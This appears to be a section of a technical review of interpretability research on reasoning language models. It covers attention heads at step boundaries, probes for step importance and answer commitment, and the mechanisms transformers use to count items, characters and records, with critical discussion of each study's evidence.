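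*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined the marker that separates the whole chain of thought from the answer. In one arithmetic word problem, the answer tokens at layer 29 attended mostly to this marker and hardly at all to the reasoning. The paper also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much the weight affects the prediction. An attention sink with a short value vector should score low on this measure, but the marker scored far higher than the reasoning, which makes it more likely that the marker carries information. However, the method estimates effects without changing anything in the model, and its results cover whole layers, so it can't identify the heads involved.

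### Heads that read the blank line after a step

Many reasoning models put a blank line between steps. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what each head contributes at these blank lines in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a keyword such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and "linear" otherwise. They then trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the blank line that ends the step.

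Some probes, mostly those for heads in the deeper layers, were more than 85% accurate. Probes trained on randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance, which suggests that information about the kind of step is concentrated at the blank line. This evidence is stronger than that for most of Chen and colleagues' splitting heads, which were labelled using statistics such as attention to commas. But the steps were labelled by keyword, so a probe could identify the kind of step from a head that merely attends back to "Wait". A stricter test would use steps that check a result without any of the keywords.

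Zhang and colleagues also changed the heads' outputs. They calculated each head's average output $v$ at the end of non-linear steps. After every new step, they subtracted a multiple of it from the head's current output $x$, in the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes:

$$\hat{x} = x - \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ should suppress non-linear reasoning and a negative one should encourage it. In one problem that normally took 17 steps, suppression reduced the number to 12 and encouragement raised it to 45. The model got the right answer each time. Over 100 problems, changing $\alpha$ changed the number of steps, but applying the same change to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes had little effect.

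This is causal evidence about a chosen group of heads, but it doesn't show that those heads represent doubt or checking. The vector $v$ is an average over non-linear steps, not the difference between non-linear and linear steps. If a head's output is 5 after linear steps and 6 after non-linear ones, subtracting 6 removes almost everything the head does at a blank line. The control heads also probably came from earlier layers on average, since accurate probes were more common in later layers.

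A refined version of the method raised accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, from 72.5% to 90.0%, a gain of seven problems, and made the solutions 37.6% shorter. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the paper reports two different results for the same model, a rise from 20.0% to 30.0% and one from 17.0% to 20.3%. The method worked best when Zhang and colleagues steered about 38% of all heads, which is too many to call a small group of specialists.

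### Heads that pick out essential steps

When a reasoning model writes its final answer, it has to select from a long text full of detours. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, found heads that seem to do this in the distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They had three other language models label the steps in solutions to fairly easy problems as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

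They then compared every essential step with every redundant one and counted how often each head gave the essential step more attention per token. Two essential and three redundant steps make six pairs, so a head that favours the essential step in five of them scores 83%. The best head scored 95% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, while most heads scored around 50% or less. These "key-focus heads" are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that answers attend mostly to the closing marker, because a few heads can behave very differently from the rest of their layer.

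A head can score highly without assessing the argument. The researchers split the text at phrases such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and kept separate any steps that begin with an expression of doubt, because these often lead to unnecessary checks. A head could therefore score well by not attending to anything after "Wait", or by attending more to early steps if most of the redundant checks come late.

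Nie and colleagues tested the scores on harder problems by deleting steps before the model wrote its final answer. Deleting the 30% of steps that the best head had attended to most made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Deleting the 30% it had attended to least made little difference, so the head's attention is a useful guide to which steps the model needs. They did not test whether the model needs the head itself, because they left it intact.

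They also used these heads to train models to write shorter solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, while the average length fell from 8,005 to 3,114 tokens. The training method they built on, which doesn't use the heads, reached 62.2% with 4,046 tokens. Compared with that method, using the heads' scores seems to have shortened the solutions without improving accuracy.

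Receiver heads attend more to sentences that express checks and doubts, whereas key-focus heads probably attend little to many of them. Both results can be right, because a sentence that redirects the reasoning may be useless once the model only has to present the solution.

### Heads that appear during reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used a form of attribution patching to compare circuits in models before and after reasoning training. They called a head "emergent" if it belonged to the circuit only after training. Training on written solutions added many emergent heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

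The researchers then set about five to ten heads to zero in two distilled Qwen models.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, without emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, without heads found only before training | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B model, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
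| 7B, without emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, without heads found only before training | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored lower on all four tests without its emergent heads, but on two of them it scored even lower without the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit. The larger model scored higher on three tests without its emergent heads. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a change of 3.3 points corresponds to one problem.

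Park and colleagues' method for finding the circuits may explain some of this inconsistency. Their clean and corrupted prompts contrasted the typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Some of the emergent heads may therefore produce the style of a reasoning model rather than its reasoning. Park and colleagues also did not test what these heads do between steps.

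### The number of the step

Other studies read the whole residual stream at a boundary, which can show that information is present but not which heads or neurons put it there. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of Llama-3.1-8B (the base model, an instruction-tuned model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1) to solve word problems in steps labelled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. For each step number, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish that step from all the others, using the residual stream at the token just before each label.

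Classifiers easily recognised Step 1 at every layer, probably because it comes straight after the prompt. Their accuracy for Step 5 was between 0.58 and 0.77 at the earliest layer, depending on the model, and passed 0.90 only after layer 6. Classifiers trained on one model usually worked on the others. The base model already had this structure, so reasoning training can't have created it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the classifiers work only because the model is about to write the next step number. After "Step 3:" and a line of reasoning, the model has to produce "Step 4:", and it can get the 4 from the earlier 3, much as a successor head continues a list. They let the instruction-tuned model answer in any format, and it still used "Step" labels in 64.5% of its answers. They then applied the old classifiers to all the free-form answers without retraining them, and accuracy at the best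 layer was between 0.83 and 0.93. Accuracy was similar for answers without "Step" labels. For the fifth segment, it was 0.91 in answers divided into paragraphs and 0.89 in numbered lists, so the classifiers don't depend on a written number.

Classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.59. This control makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out text length as the explanation, because shuffling also breaks the labels' connection with position. The original classifiers also worked on a harder mathematics test and on general knowledge questions, so they can't depend on an exact token count, but they could still depend on a rough measure of how much text came before. Shuffling labels only among steps at similar positions would be a stricter control.

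The content of the text may also contribute. In some free-form formats, the best results for Steps 1 and 3 came from the earliest layer, where the vector contains little information beyond the current token and its surroundings. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because each classifier only answers yes or no. If one boundary in six belongs to Step 5, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 83% of the time.

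Sun and colleagues intervened on whole layers of the model. They calculated the average direction in the residual stream from the ends of steps to the point just before the final answer. Pushing the residual stream along this direction shortened the reasoning, and pushing it the opposite way lengthened it. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by about one point, while strong ones made the model repeat itself. The intervention affects when the model stops, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the number of the current step. The researchers describe finding the heads and neurons behind these patterns as an open problem.

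### Which steps matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a step important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. They studied five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Each time, they took the part of the reasoning that was enough for a correct answer and removed as many steps as possible, starting with those that gradients ranked as least influential.

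On average, 18 to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and test. Removing steps in random order left 22 to 33%, so most steps were unnecessary and the ranking helped only a little.

The researchers then trained a probe to distinguish important steps from removable ones. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model saw a step without the text before it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could only read the text, reached no more than 60%. The probe also did much better than a regression model that used the step's length, position, wording and other surface features.

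This information isn't concentrated at the boundary. The full probe, which used every layer and averaged over all the tokens in a step, did better than probes restricted to one layer or to the first, middle or last token, and no layer stood out. But the full probe was a small neural network, so it could have computed part of the answer itself. Its training and test data also excluded steps that influenced the answer but turned out to be removable, which were probably the hardest to classify. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps from the text but never removed the information about importance from the activations, so they showed that this information can be decoded, but not that the models use it.

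### The step at which a model commits to its answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase, $p_i - p_{i-1}$. For example, if the confidences after five sentences are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

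The change is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma's answer was often settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43 to 68%. Much of the text after the boundary consisted of doubts and checks that did not change the answer.

This seems to conflict with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that doubts and plans have an unusually large influence. But they excluded the part of each solution after the model settled on an answer. They also tried forcing an early answer, as Scalena and colleagues did, and by that measure calculations had the largest effect. The commitment boundary may therefore mark the calculation that makes the answer available, even if an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

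To check the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. This comparison exaggerates the boundary's importance, because in the first condition they also deleted all the later text, so the model had no chance to notice an error. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the text after the boundary sometimes matters.

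They also trained probes on the residual stream at the end of each sentence to detect when the model had settled on its final answer. On new problems from the set used for training, the probes detected this at or after the boundary in 92% of solutions for gpt-oss-20b, 98% for Qwen and 62% for Gemma, but at the boundary sentence itself in only 27%, 4% and 15%. Since detection usually came late, the probes may partly respond to how a model writes once it has an answer, for example when it starts to check its work.

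Stopping gpt-oss-20b as soon as its probe detected a final answer preserved 89% of its normal accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Requiring five such detections in a row preserved 98% of its accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. These experiments show that the model didn't need much of the text, but not that the activations the probe reads cause it to commit to an answer, because the researchers changed only the text.

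## Keeping count, from small models to long reasoning traces

To count the apples in a list, a model has to track both a quantity and its place in a sequence, because each apple adds one to the previous count. Successor heads solve only part of this problem. They increment written numbers, such as turning 4 into 5, but a list of apples contains no written numbers.

### Attention and neurons in a one-layer model

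In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer networks to report how often each letter in a sequence occurs. The correct output for A, B, D, D, B, B is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their main experiments used sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32. The networks learned two methods, which divide the computation differently between attention and the MLP.

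In "relation-based counting", attention compares the letters, and the MLP needs very few neurons to read off the result. The softmax function makes this difficult because the attention weights sum to one whatever the count is. A marker at the start of the sequence solves the problem, because its share of the attention can vary with the count. In one trained network, each letter attended less to its own copies than to other letters. In a simplified version, a letter gives no weight to itself or its copies, and equal weight to the marker and each of the other letters. In the example, there are five letters other than A, so the marker gets 1/6 of A's attention. The marker gets 1/5 from D, which occurs twice, and 1/4 from B, which occurs three times. Its weight therefore encodes the count, even though the marker might look like an attention sink with no function.

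In "inventory-based counting", attention only averages the sequence, and the MLP has a neuron for every letter in the alphabet. At a B in the example, the residual stream contains the B itself plus one sixth of each letter in the sequence. The neuron for B therefore receives 1 + 3/6. A fixed bias subtracts 1, leaving 3/6, which means that three of the six letters are B. The neuron for D receives only 2/6, so subtracting 1 gives a negative number and the neuron outputs zero.

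One network with the marker reached 99.9% accuracy using two neurons. Without the marker, networks with softmax attention needed about as many neurons as there were letters. A small change in design can affect whether heads or neurons seem to do the counting. These networks could attend in both directions and had no information about position, so their methods may not apply directly to language models.

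### Counting characters in a line

Counting characters helps language models predict line breaks, because much of their training text is wrapped at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks, although it receives tokens rather than characters and is not given the line width. When they wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

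In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To work this out, it needs the current line's character count, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the current count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average vectors for the counts form a twisted curve rather than a straight line, somewhat like the number helix in GPT-J. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. Bending the curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors for large counts very long, and lets a head rotate one count's vector to match another's.

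Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that use such a rotation. The vector at each line break contains the width of the line it ends. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the curves for count and width so that the current count matches a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between count and width directions never exceeded about 0.25 in the residual stream, but after the head's rotation it was close to 1 for pairs in which the count was a little below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

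One boundary head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain in the line. Other heads use different offsets, and the combined output of all the heads distinguishes the two cases. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

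The researchers tested the account by removing the six dimensions that contain the count. Prediction error increased greatly only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts also changed whether the model broke the line.

Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks sections in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted this string into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, it drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

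The model splits the counting of characters among several heads. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Each of the five first-layer heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Here too, an attention-sink token helps the model count.

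The details may differ in other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that several open-weight model families predict line breaks reliably, but information about position usually peaks in their middle layers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that a fixed helix fitted to a base model's states for 20 to 300 characters explained only 18% of the variation. Removing the helix's directions had little effect within the study's usual range but caused larger errors on wider lines.

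### Counters in lists

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B lists such as "apple, apple, apple". Their method, CountScope, copies one token's activations into a prompt that contains a placeholder and asks how many items there are. The model answered 5 with a probability of about 1.00 when given activations from the fifth apple, and 9 with a probability of 0.84 when given those from the ninth. Each item's activations therefore seem to hold a running count.

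The model could recount the list at every item or add one to an earlier count. To find out which, the researchers copied the last $k$ items of a source list over the first $k$ items of a target list. If the counter simply continues from the copied items, the answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k .$$

For lists of 7 and 5 with two items copied, this gives 10. The score averages the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. When the question came before the list, it was 0.90 for two copied items, 0.71 for three and only 0.23 for one. When the question came after the list, it never exceeded 0.16. The evidence for a continuing counter is therefore good only when the model receives the counting question before the list, and even then copying one item is not enough.

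Commas may be part of the reason, because they also carry the count. When the researchers replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 on average. If the model relies on both apples and commas, its answer would not fully reflect a change to a single apple.

Hasani and colleagues also found that larger counts could be decoded only in later layers, with the counts from 1 to 9 appearing in order between about layers 5 and 16. They argue that the number of layers limits how high a model can count before it writes anything.

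To get around that limit, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided the lists with vertical bars and asked models to write the count for each part before the total (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*).

| Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy, %) | 11–20 items | 21–30 items | 31–40 items | 41–50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, answer only | 38 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
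| Plain list, written steps | 45 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Divided list, answer only | 20 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Divided list, written steps | 95 | 61 | 38 | 24 |

Neither change helped much alone. CountScope showed that the counter restarts after each bar, which keeps every partial count small, but the model then has to add the partial counts. It added them much better when it had written them down. Most of the remaining errors were in the partial counts rather than the addition.

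When the researchers blocked heads one at a time, head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for writing the partial counts, and head 1 in the same layer mattered most for writing the total. They also took one response with partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 and another with 5, 6 and 3, and swapped the activations around the second count in layers 18 to 24. The totals changed from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. The model therefore calculates the total from the stored partial counts instead of counting the original list again. Since the swap included the activations of the written number, it doesn't show that the model keeps a separate, unwritten total.

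### Fetching one record at a time

In a long document, the items to be counted may be thousands of tokens apart, with no separators between them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records about cities through long passages and asked 12 groups of models how many there were. Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

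The researchers then examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, some heads spread their attention over all the records just before the answer. Shan and colleagues call this "broad retrieval" and measure it with

$$B = \frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j .$$

$M$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to the records, $N$ is the number of records, and $p_j$ is the fraction of $M$ that goes to record $j$. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the attention is spread, and $e^H$ is the effective number of records.

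Suppose there are four records and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on them. If it spreads that attention evenly, each $p_j$ is 1/4, $e^H$ is 4, and $B$ is 0.8 × 4 ÷ 4 = 0.8. If it puts the whole 0.8 on one record, $e^H$ is 1 and $B$ is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. A head therefore scores high only if it gives the records a lot of attention and covers most of them.

When the models reason, other heads attend to the next record just before the model writes it. Each head's score for this "targeted retrieval" is the share of its attention on that record. The researchers ablated the heads with the highest scores and, for comparison, random heads from the same layers. For direct answers, they ablated 32 heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma at the last token. For reasoning, they ablated 128 heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma from one point in the list onwards.

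| Effect of ablation | Qwen, selected heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, selected heads | Gemma, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: change in the reported count, as % of the true count | 54.5 | 4.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning: rise in failures to write the next record (points) | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning: rise in wrong final counts (points) | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The final counts are weak evidence for specialised heads, because removing random heads also made many of them wrong. A single missed record makes a count wrong, and the ablation affected every later token. Even an intact model would find all of 20 records only about 67% of the time if it missed each one with a probability of 2%. The effect on the next record is better evidence, because removing random heads had much less effect there.

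### Does the model keep a counter as it reasons?

A model that fetches records in order needs to track its position. The researchers looked for this position in the residual stream at the end of each item. With ten records, a simple classifier identified an item's place in Qwen's written list 98% of the time. When the model answered directly, the same kind of classifier identified a record's place in the passage only 46% of the time. However, the written lists in this comparison numbered their items. Unlike the step classifiers for Llama models, which also worked on unnumbered text, this classifier may simply have recognised the written numbers.

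Shan and colleagues therefore used lists without numbers for their main causal test. Suppose the passage contains records for Lima, Oslo, Cairo, Delhi and Quito, in that order, and the model has just written the third, Cairo. The researchers replace the state at the end of "Cairo" with the state from the end of the fourth item, Delhi. Normally the model would write Delhi next. If the state encodes the model's position in the list, the model should skip Delhi and write Quito.

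Qwen skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched each item with its own state, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so twice. After a skip, Qwen continued with the following record without another patch in all 24 cases, and Gemma did so in 20 of 21. Few experiments on written reasoning show so directly that changing a state at one step changes what the model does over the next two.

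But the state might not be a counter. Shan and colleagues note that it carries the record's content as well as the count. The copied state could contain "Delhi", and a head could then find the record that follows Delhi in the passage without using a number. A researcher could test this by copying the state for Delhi from another passage in which Delhi comes eighth. The model should continue with the ninth record if it uses the number, but still write Quito if it uses the content.

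The models take the final count from the written list. With the list held fixed, removing the activations of the original records left accuracy unchanged at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Removing the activations of the list lowered accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers to count characters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. One learned to list the characters before answering and reached 95% accuracy, with targeted heads in its last layer. The other learned to answer directly and levelled off at 21%, with broad heads in its first layer. Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce targeted heads without reinforcement learning if the training text contains lists to imitate.

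### Counts that don't reach the answer

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses the term "construction hypothesis" for the idea that reasoning creates a count that is missing when a model answers directly. The simplest form of this hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the fact that probes easily find a count in models that answer directly and get the answer wrong.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked models how many animals of one kind a passage mentioned. Linear probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in models from the Qwen3, Mistral and Pythia families. A high $R^2$ does not guarantee exact counts, because a probe that was always off by one on counts from 1 to 20 would still score about 0.97. But for Qwen3-8B, rounding the probe's estimate gave the right digit 98.7% of the time, while the model itself chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time.

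Garcia found that the direction representing the count was almost perpendicular to the rows of the model's final output matrix that score the digits. The cosine similarities were at most 0.032, about the same as for random directions. On this account, the model represents the count in a form that its output matrix can't convert into a digit.

Retraining only the output matrix's rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 60.7% when it had to choose a digit. When it could write freely, its accuracy was 0% because other tokens scored higher than the digits. Training small changes to the query and value matrices in every layer raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1%, so the output matrix is only part of the problem.

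The geometry also can't explain the errors by itself. On more natural prompts, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, yet the count was just as close to perpendicular to the digit rows. Later layers can presumably convert the count into a form the output matrix can use, more reliably for some prompts than others. Garcia attributes the fix to better routing by attention. But with one training run per method, changing only the MLPs gave 96.0% accuracy in free writing, compared with 63.5% for changing the query and value matrices. The fix therefore doesn't show that attention caused the errors.

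*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes counting errors to a failure of routing. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found another difficulty in two models with about 30 billion parameters. The count could still be decoded when the answer was wrong, but the average states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for small counts. Shan and colleagues found the same crowding when Qwen and Gemma answered directly. A model may therefore represent a large count too imprecisely to use it, even if a probe can still estimate it.

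Experiments also differ on whether the decoded count affects the answer. Hasani and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5-7B's answer on short lists by adding the difference between the average states for two positions. Shan and colleagues tried steering direct answers along the direction their probe had found, using ten prompts with three records for each model, but could not reliably raise or lower the count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) shifted the count at every item in six open-weight models. The answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift in three of them and did not change in the other three. The study also found directions in the late layers that controlled the answer, but they were just as active when the model copied or retrieved a number as when it counted.
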